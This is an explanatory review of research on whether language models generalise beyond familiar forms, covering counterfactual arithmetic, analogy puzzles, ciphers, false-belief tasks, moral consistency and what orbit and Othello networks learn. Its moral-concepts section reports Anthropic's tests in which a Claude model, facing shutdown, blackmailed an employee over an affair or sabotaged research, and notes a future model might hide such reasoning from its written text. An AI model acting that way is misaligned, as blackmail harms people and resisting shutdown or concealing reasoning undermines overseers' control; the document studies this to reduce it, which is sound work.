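Researchers could help separate misreading from misunderstanding in these experiments by having the model write out the question in clean form before answering, and scoring that text separately. Golikov and colleagues already asked for the clean version in their scrambled problems. If a model restores the question correctly but repeatedly answers it incorrectly, even though it reliably solves the same question when given clean text, misreading can't be the explanation.

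## Do skills carry over to unfamiliar versions of a task?

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries at nine instead of ten. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, which gives 100. Researchers call this a counterfactual task because it keeps a familiar method but changes one convention.

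Someone who understands addition should be able to add in base 9, though perhaps slowly, because only the number that triggers a carry has changed. Relying on the memorised fact that 27 + 62 = 89 gives the wrong answer. Counterfactual tasks like this are therefore a stricter test than the reworded arithmetic problems, where recognising a familiar problem still helps.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

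*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 on counterfactual versions of 11 tasks. These versions change the conventions a task assumes, such as the number base. If a model has a general method for a task, it should do about equally well under any conventions, provided the versions are equally hard.

A model could also fail because it ignored the instruction about the base. To check for this, the researchers separately asked it which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy in adding two-digit numbers, and the last row shows its score on this check.

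| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Check: what number comes next? | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 usually knew how to count in base 9 but couldn't reliably add in it. It also did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so these probably appear more often in the training text, which wouldn't affect accuracy if GPT-4 were using a general procedure for carrying.

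With step-by-step prompts, however, sixteen worked examples reduced GPT-4's gap between base-10 and base-9 addition from about 60 points to 11.5. Sixteen sums are too few to memorise base-9 addition from, so GPT-4 must have been able to carry out most of the procedure once it saw how to set out the work. Wu and colleagues conclude that these models both reason and recite. They also found that models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the counterfactual ones.

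The drop in accuracy varied widely between tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting the output of programs fell from 73.5% in Python to 24.8% in an invented language that was identical except that it numbered list items from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 gave the correct coordinates of objects from compass directions 98% of the time on a normal map, but only 9% of the time when the directions were rotated by 180 degrees, even though it always answered correctly when tested on which way the new directions pointed. On logic problems, its accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense, and people also reason less accurately about such premises.

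The study has no human scores. The researchers expect that people might also do worse in a hurry, but not with plenty of time. This is a guess, though a plausible one for base 9, where a careful adult can count on their fingers. The researchers also point out that base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average, which makes them a little harder for anyone, but this can't explain a fall from 100% to 23.4%.

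### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

The longest dispute about counterfactual tasks concerns puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s to study analogy. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave new puzzles of this kind to GPT-3 and 57 students. Overall, GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students', so where students got half the puzzles right, GPT-3 would get about 64% right. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same types of puzzle. GPT-3 could also often apply a rule about letters to words, for example by changing "cold cool warm" to "cold cool hot". The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy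 without direct training in it.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have learnt from web pages that discuss such puzzles. They scrambled the alphabet, printed the new order above each puzzle, and made the letters move two places instead of one. With both changes, GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 students did about as well as before. GPT-3 held up on the other two types, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, neither of which requires finding a new letter in the alphabet.

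The longer step was part of the cause, because it lowered GPT-3's accuracy on most types of puzzle even in the normal alphabet. Hodel and West also tested GPT-3 on the scrambled alphabet with one-place steps, but didn't test people on that version. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested both people and models on reordered alphabets without the longer step. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters and kept the simplest puzzles otherwise the same. They also replaced the letters with symbols in some puzzles. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant across the alphabets and averaged 75%. The models' accuracy fell, especially with symbols, and averaged 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4.

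The contrast was much weaker on harder puzzles. When a puzzle required one more step, such as applying the rule to doubled letters or a reversed sequence, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 averaged 27%. People also did substantially worse on these puzzles with symbols than with letters. So the evidence that people transfer the skill easily and models don't comes mostly from the easier puzzles.

### Was the problem only counting?

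Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled puzzles test counting as well as analogy. In one of their examples, the scrambled alphabet includes the runs k w b f z t and q a h v g m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way that q a h v changes to q a h m. The last letter moves two places in this alphabet, from v past g to m, so f becomes t and the answer is k w b t. To solve this, a model has to work out how far apart letters are in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting.

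The researchers therefore gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. On the example above, it wrote a short program to look up each letter's position, found that the last one had gone from 15 to 17 (counting from zero), and applied the same change to f. Nobody had told it to use code or to look at positions. Its accuracy with code was statistically indistinguishable from a new group of people's, and it did significantly worse without code.

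This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule once it had the positions. It doesn't show that counting was the only obstacle, because some of the improvement may have come from written reasoning. The researchers told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning. They didn't include a version that could reason in words but not run code, which would have separated the two effects.

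Matching people was also a modest achievement here. GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles (58%), calculated from the error counts that Webb and colleagues published. Nearly half of its mistakes followed some other valid rule, about the same share as in people. But it failed nine of the ten puzzles in which it had to extend a sequence with a two-place jump, because it assumed a one-place jump and never used code to check. The researchers take this as more evidence that counting is the bottleneck. But GPT-4 also failed to notice that it needed to count, which few people would blame on poor arithmetic.

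Counting can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. In a digit matrix, the solver fills in the missing number in a three-by-three grid by finding the pattern in its rows and columns. GPT-4 solved 81% of these puzzles when the gap was in its usual place at the bottom right. When the gap was in a random position, GPT-4 solved only 48%, while people's accuracy rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could correctly report where the gap was, and replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its accuracy.

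A likely explanation is the order of the text. When the gap is at the end, the model only has to continue the text, which is what it was trained to do. When the gap is in the middle, the model has to use numbers that come after the gap. People can look at the grid in any order. If this is right, GPT-4 had learned to find these patterns but had trouble using that ability when the answer didn't come next in the text. GPT-4 was also prompted to give only the answer, so it couldn't first rewrite the grid in a more convenient order.

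### Children, adults and a list of symbols

College students and paid online participants are used to tests, so their success might come from practice with puzzles. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) therefore included 42 children aged seven to nine, along with 62 adults and four models. The study appeared in a journal in 2026, but its models date from 2024.

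Everyone worked on five easy puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then matching puzzles in the Greek alphabet and in an invented order of keyboard symbols. The researchers told the children that the unfamiliar characters were "secret code" letters. The symbol order was `@ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. In one symbol puzzle, `@ %` changes to `@ ^`, and the solver has to change `# ~` in the same way. The last symbol moves forward two places, so the answer is `# {`. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

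| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o beat the children by 23 points in the Latin alphabet and lost to them by 19 on the symbols. The children weren't very good at the puzzles, but the alphabet made no difference to their scores. That consistency is better evidence of a transferable skill than GPT-4o's higher score on familiar letters. It also shows that the symbol puzzles aren't simply harder, because then the children should have done worse on them too.

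To find out what went wrong, Stevenson and colleagues asked the models which symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama did badly on this with the symbols, so it may have failed the analogies because it couldn't locate symbols in the list. Claude did about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogies still got worse. It could work out the order but didn't reliably apply it to the analogies, much like GPT-4, which could count in base 9 but not add. All the models could still apply a rule about repeating symbols, which doesn't depend on the order of the list.

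Some of the models' wrong answers were defensible because they followed a different rule from the intended one. If a b changes to a c, then g h could change to g c, on the rule that the last letter becomes c. The researchers counted this as an error. Answers of this kind made up 13% of GPT-4o's answers and 21% of Gemma's across the three alphabets, but people never gave them.

A more serious limitation is that the models could write at most ten tokens, so they had to answer immediately, while the children could look at the list for as long as they liked. The study shows that models from 2024 couldn't transfer this skill without written reasoning, but it doesn't establish whether reasoning models can. This would be easy to test, since a model can write out a numbered list of 12 symbols in a few lines.

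### Common tasks and likely answers

These experiments compare a familiar version of a task with an unfamiliar one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) went further and predicted where models would fail from how they are trained. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the task is common in that text, when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, and, to a lesser extent, when the question is. They expected this even for exact procedures, where likelihood should not matter.

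A model that can decode one shift cipher may fail on another. Decoding means moving every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "Jryy" becomes "Well". A shift of 12 is no harder to understand, but it appears less than a hundredth as often in internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

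That answer is fluent English but has little to do with the coded message. Accuracy depended on how likely the answer was, as well as on the shift. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

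Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. For a coded message c and a possible answer a,

P(a | c) ∝ P(c | a) × P(a).

P(a) is how likely the answer is as text, and P(c | a) is how well it fits the code. If a system decodes perfectly, P(c | a) is zero for every wrong answer, so P(a) makes no difference. But if the system is slightly unsure about one word, P(c | a) might be only nine times as high for the right word as for a wrong one. If the wrong word is 20 times as likely in that sentence, the odds for the right word are 9 to 20, a probability of only 31%. A small uncertainty about the procedure therefore leads to a large error when the answer is unusual.

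This is some of the best evidence that next-word training causes brittleness, because McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from the training method and then confirmed them on two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Marcus's view also predicts a link between accuracy and how common a pattern is. But the results don't show that the models lack the procedure for decoding a cipher entirely, because there are too many possible sentences for a model to get 13% of the unlikely ones right by guessing.

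The same researchers later tested o1, a model trained to write out its reasoning. It did much better overall than earlier models, particularly on rare versions of common tasks, but it still performed better when the task and the answer were common.

### False beliefs

The same question arises for concepts about people. Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether children understand that others can be wrong. In a standard story, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. Children who understand this say that the first person will look in the old place. These stories are famous, so a model could have learned the usual answer from text.

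The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski tried to rule out memorised answers. He had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks by hand. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. But a model that had memorised the usual plot could still get many new stories right if it had learned to answer with the object's old location, or with whatever the container's label says.

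Tomer Ullman tested whether GPT-3.5 could still tell what a character believes after small changes to a story removed the character's false belief. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still said that the person believed the bag contained chocolate. In many of his examples, the model passed the original story and failed the altered one.

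These results are compatible, because GPT-3.5 was the weaker model and Ullman aimed to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they happen. They show that a good score on the standard stories can come from something other than the concept of belief. A person who had that concept and noticed the word "transparent" would hardly fail to take it into account. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models more robust on tasks of this kind.

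A controlled study from November 2026 suggests that models may instead track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, as a false belief or an out-of-date photograph does. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found a group of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens, that track this difference. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B, with some further tests on Gemma 2 27B. The same pattern appeared in stories about photographs, which involve nobody's point of view, and even in tasks that don't use ordinary language.

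This is evidence of transfer, because we would not expect the same pattern with photographs if the models had only memorised the plot of false-belief stories. The result also fits the idea that machine understanding can differ from ours, since the models seem to handle beliefs partly as a special case of something more general. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

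A general mismatch detector could also explain Ullman's result, though nobody has shown that GPT-3.5 had one. The label "chocolate" is false whether or not the bag is transparent. A model that detected the mismatch between label and contents, but didn't account for whether the person could see inside, would treat both versions as false-belief stories. One could test this by giving Qwen the transparent-bag version and seeing whether the same attention heads respond to the label or to what the person believes.

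### New rules in new symbols

Most of these results come from models released before 2025. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A²RBench*, tested 14 models, including several from the second half of 2025, on 1,054 automatically generated puzzles. The puzzles work like those in ARC, but some use sequences or three-dimensional blocks instead of grids. A language model writes each rule as a program f, together with a second program g that is supposed to reverse it. A computer then checks that

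g(f(x)) = x

for every input x in the puzzle. This catches many faulty programs without human help.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, at 40.9%, followed by GPT-5 at 39.0%. People attempted a smaller subset and scored 68.5%, compared with 39.8% for the best model on that subset.

The researchers also tested whether models depended on familiar symbols. In the puzzles whose rules concern only structure, they replaced every symbol with another, such as 0 with a and 1 with b. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models.

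| Model | Original symbols | New symbols | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.2 | 22.8 | 17.4 |
| o4-mini | 36.5 | 20.2 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.3 | 34.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 1.7 |

GPT-5 did best with the original symbols but fell behind Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 with the new ones. The published averages imply about 350 puzzles of each kind, so a drop of four or five points could be chance, but one of more than 16 couldn't. The averages also show that the overall scores include the puzzles with new symbols. Without those puzzles, GPT-5 would lead with about 47%, against 44% for Gemini, even though it was the more brittle of the two.

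The low scores are harder to interpret because a puzzle's examples may fit more than one rule. The check with g guarantees only that each rule gives one output and that the output can be reversed, although Ma and colleagues say it guarantees a unique solution. Suppose 1 2 becomes 2 1 and 3 4 becomes 4 3. The rule might be to reverse the whole list or to swap the first two items. Both are reversible, so both pass the check, but the first turns 5 6 7 into 7 6 5 and the second turns it into 6 5 7. A solver who picks the unintended rule gets the puzzle wrong even though that rule fits the examples.

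This may partly explain why people missed nearly a third of the puzzles. It can't easily explain why models did so much worse than people on the same subset, unless people are better at guessing which rule a puzzle's author would prefer. They may well be, since the puzzles were developed from 20 rules in ARC, which Chollet designed around human intuitions.

Some of the scores also look suspicious. Qwen3-8B got 0.0% on everything, while the slightly larger Qwen3-14B got 14.2%. Gemini 3 Flash, at 13.1%, did worse than GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Scores like these could come from answers in the wrong format or from errors by the language model that graded them. Many such faults would lower both of a model's scores, so the drops for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini are more trustworthy than the ranking of models. These drops show that at least some leading models from 2025 still relied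 heavily on familiar symbols, though Claude's small drop shows that not every model from that year did.

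## Do models apply moral concepts consistently?

Moral concepts such as harm, honesty and responsibility are harder to test than base-9 sums or false-belief stories because people disagree about the right answer in many cases. Developers also train models to act on these concepts, not just discuss them, so a model can fail by explaining honesty correctly and then deceiving a user.

A model can correctly label its plan as blackmail and still carry it out, as one of Anthropic's tests shows. In the test, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down, and that Kyle is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that decided to use the affair against him. It wrote that this "could be considered blackmail", added that the stakes were high, and went ahead.

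A model's moral answers or actions may be inconsistent for at least three reasons: the model may lack the concept, it may have the concept but not act on it, or the question may have no agreed answer.

### Answering "no" to both questions

Suppose a patient has an operation booked for tomorrow. "Should she cancel it?" and "Should she go ahead with it?" offer the same choice, so a model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself.

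*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas. Its first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the models were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and they gave advice in some prompts and played a participant in others. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually preferred inaction, more so than people did.

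A second study, with 490 people according to the preprint, found the same preference for inaction. Cheung and colleagues also found that, unlike people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when a different wording made "no" stand for the opposite choice.

The bias towards "no" is much better evidence of brittleness than the bias towards inaction. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. Someone with that view might refuse to arrange a risky operation and also refuse to cancel one already booked, without contradiction. But no moral view makes the right choice depend on whether the question says "cancel" or "go ahead".

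Even so, the models could have the concept of harm and still be biased towards "no", because their training to refuse dangerous requests may have made "no" a safe default. Researchers could check by having models reply "cancel" or "go ahead" instead. If the contradictions disappeared, it would mean the answer format had caused them.

### A friend and an injured deer

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer and older models on a larger set of paired dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver should ask them to do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver should stop them. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version but lets it die quickly in the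 second, so a model whose answers depend only on the outcome should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

To find dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini answer both versions of each dilemma as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept a dilemma only if at least one of these characters favoured one outcome in both versions and at least one other favoured the opposite outcome in both. This left 218 of 657 dilemmas. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the models gave each combination of answers. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

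| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

Gemma answered "no" 77% of the time overall. Random answers with that share of "no" would favour the same outcome in both versions 35% of the time, so Gemma's 44% is only slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far more consistent, but nearly all its errors went one way. An undecided model with no bias should answer "yes" to both versions about as often as "no" to both. Grok's errors fit this pattern, unlike Claude's.

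The test can't show whether these models prefer inaction or just prefer the word "no", because "no" always means doing nothing. GPT-4o, the exception in the study by Cheung and colleagues, had the lowest rate of answering "no" to both. This suggests the word matters, though one model is weak evidence. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would separate the two biases, since "yes" would then mean doing nothing.

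The models answered "no" to both questions more often when moral theories disagreed about a dilemma. The eight models tested first did so in 30% of the selected dilemmas and about 12% of the rejected ones. For the other five, which included Claude and Grok, the figures were 17% and 6%. But "disagreement" here means that one small model gave different answers when it played different philosophers, and those answers may not match what real philosophers would say. There was also no human comparison.

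### Stating a principle first

Lee and colleagues also tested whether stating a moral principle helps a model apply it. They asked the first eight models to state their general position in one sentence, without referring to the action in the question, and then answer. Six became more consistent. GPT-4o mini, for example, favoured the same outcome in 75% of pairs, up from 53%. Llama 3.1 8B became less consistent, dropping from 46% to 10%, and answered "no" to both questions 90% of the time.

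Ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped about as much on average. In one dilemma, a colleague illegally gave free medicine to poor patients. Without reasoning first, Llama 3.1 70B answered "no" both when asked whether to report him and when asked whether to withdraw a report. When it reasoned first, it gave most weight to the patients in both versions, so it answered "no" to reporting him and "yes" to withdrawing the report.

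However, Llama 3.1 70B became less consistent overall, falling from 84% to 75%, because it more often answered "yes" to both versions. Across all eight models, moral language wasn't a reliable sign of consistency. Models used it in 61% of the cases that changed from a double "no" to a consistent pair, and in 62% of those that changed to a double "yes". The models wrote their reasoning separately for each version, so they may have relied on different principles for each. A useful follow-up would give a model the principle it stated in the first version and ask it to apply that principle to the second.

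Asking models to give a tentative answer and then argue against it made the results worse, as did asking them to imagine the reversed version. The researchers suggest that a model that commits to inaction early may use the rest of its reasoning to justify that choice.

### Whose side of the story

Judgements about responsibility also depend on who tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on the same moral conflicts told in different ways. Surface noise had comparatively little effect, but changing the point of view often changed the verdict. The verdict also depended on how the researchers asked for it, for instance as a fixed label or as open-ended advice. In many cases, the way they asked determined whether the models blamed the narrator.

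Some sensitivity to point of view may be reasonable, since a narrator can make some facts more prominent than others, but siding with whoever is speaking is not. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for its own moral arguments. Afterwards, the model's answers no longer depended much on the order of the options. But it still sided with the narrator from both perspectives almost as often as before (44.0% of the time, down from 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing slightly more often. A test that only shuffled the options would have missed this more important inconsistency and made the model look much better than it was.

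### Training on reasons instead of refusals

In the blackmail test, the problem is what a model does after it has recognised the moral issue. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail and how to prevent it. They concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, while the test had the model use software tools on its own. They think that outside the chat setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in such stories. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. This is a clear example of brittleness, because the AI's name should make no difference to whether sabotage is wrong.

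The researchers then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens of training text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of ethics and values | about 29 million | about 3% |
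| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows are the best evidence that reasons matter. In both sets, the AI refuses to do something wrong in a scenario much like the test, but in one set it explains more of the ethics behind its choice. That difference reduced misbehaviour from 15% to 3%.

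The last row is better evidence of whether the model learned a concept. A model trained on thousands of scenarios similar to the blackmail test could pass it by learning a pattern, such as ignoring any compromising information in an email. That pattern would be of little use in a situation with no emails. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma, and the AI only talks and has no tools. To do well on the blackmail test after training on these examples, the model had to apply something it learned from advising people to its own actions.

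Kutasov and colleagues used a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, to see how far the improvement extended. Training on scenarios similar to the original test improved results on that test but not on the audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same difference. It had trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

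The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the advice examples also differed in quality. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers and then rewrote them to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. So training on advice wasn't enough unless the reasoning in it was good.

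This detail also suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 had the concept but didn't reliably apply it to its own actions. The same model that blackmailed Kyle wrote the advice that largely stopped the blackmail. It was shown the relevant part of the constitution while rewriting, so it may have taken some of the reasoning from there, but it could at least recognise good reasoning and apply it to a new dilemma.

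Alternatively, the model may have learned to be cautious in general. A model that never does anything drastic will never blackmail anyone, whether or not it understands blackmail. To rule this out, researchers could add scenarios where a drastic step is right, such as using an approved channel to report a safety fault that a manager wants to hide. A model that understands blackmail should take that step and still refuse to blackmail anyone.

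In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. The experimental models that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less. But the models also differed in how much of this text they had trained on, which could have separately improved recall and reduced blackmail.

### How far such training reaches

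Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from people who investigate Claude's failures, and they give no rate, but it covers newer models than the blackmail experiments did.

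Some newer evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues report the best results of a long search, on problems that researchers already knew how to measure, while Lindsey describes what often happens. The failure of direct training in *Teaching Claude Why* is an example of the pattern Lindsey describes. Together, the findings suggest that moral training can carry over to new situations but that developers can't assume it has.

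### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can test whether a model lacks a moral concept by showing it a record of an act it might commit and asking, in a new conversation, whether the act is wrong. The cases should include similar acts that differ morally, such as a threat to expose an affair and an honest warning about a conflict of interest. If the model can't distinguish such acts in cases where people agree, it probably lacks the concept.

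If a model judges the cases correctly but commits the act anyway, the concept isn't governing its behaviour. Researchers can test this by keeping the act the same and changing only the pressure, for instance by removing the threat of shutdown or giving the model another name. If the behaviour changes while the judgement doesn't, that would be strong evidence for this explanation. Fluent moral discussion can't settle the matter, since a model could produce it whether or not the concept governs its behaviour.

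To test the third explanation, researchers need people's answers to the same dilemmas. If a model is inconsistent only where people disagree, the problem may lie in the questions, and a low score is weak evidence about the model's concepts. But if a model changes its advice when the wording changes from "cancel" to "go ahead", one of its two answers must be wrong whichever moral view is correct, so disagreement among people can't excuse the inconsistency.

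The second explanation may become harder to test. The evidence from the blackmail case came from what the model wrote before it acted, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A future model could recognise blackmail and go ahead without mentioning it in writing, and researchers couldn't tell from its text alone whether it had recognised the blackmail.

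## What does training on text build inside a model?

A model's answers often can't show what produced them, as the blackmail case illustrates. Two kinds of experiment give more direct evidence. In one, researchers train a network on data that follow a known rule, then test whether the network has learned the rule. In the other, they examine how a trained network internally represents what it reads. Both bear on the dispute about training. If next-word prediction mostly teaches shortcuts, a network could predict rule-following data almost perfectly without learning the rule. If Sutskever is right that good prediction requires a representation of the process behind the data, a network that predicts the data well should represent the rule.

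### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity. The force between a planet and the sun is

F = G m₁m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also answers many questions that ellipses don't, such as how hard the sun pulls on a planet at each point of its orbit.

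Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect), even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

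The researchers looked for Newton's mechanics in the network using what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a learner generalises from very little data. A learner that represents orbits in terms of masses, positions and velocities will use those quantities when it generalises from a few examples of a new task. The researchers therefore made 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of these quantities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network had represented orbits in Newton's way, each copy should have given similar outputs for systems with similar masses, positions and velocities. Instead, the copies often gave similar outputs for very different systems and different outputs for similar ones.

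The researchers also tested the force directly. They gave the network 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did badly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a short formula that matched its predictions. For one sample of systems, the best formula was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't even include the distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all wrong. A simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same search to Newton's law every time.

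Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it makes up a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence of that, because the search could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses, and it would fit a strange formula to any set of poor predictions. The important result is that the predictions were poor. Missing information can't explain this. The network couldn't have inferred a planet's mass from its path, which hardly depends on that mass, but in the test on our solar system the researchers removed the masses from the problem by scaling each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. The network still failed.

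They found something similar in networks trained on moves from the board game Othello. A transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. When the researchers trained one such network further to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. The network seems to have tracked as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

What the transformer learned from predicting moves still helped it with a new question about the board, although it hadn't learned a complete representation of the board. After further training to identify which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an identical network that had never learned to predict moves.

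### Kepler inside the network

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit network's failure partly to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring intervals are no more alike than the tokens for two random words. The network therefore had to learn from scratch which positions are close together, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates back from its tokens, a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can't measure distances well, and the law of gravity depends on distance.

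They then trained transformers on simpler orbits with one planet, using ordinary numbers instead of tokens. They also added a little noise to the past positions so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. With these changes, the network predicted orbits accurately but still did not learn Newton's law. When it received the past 100 positions as input, the researchers could read the measurements of the ellipse from its internal numbers almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). The network had in effect learned Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

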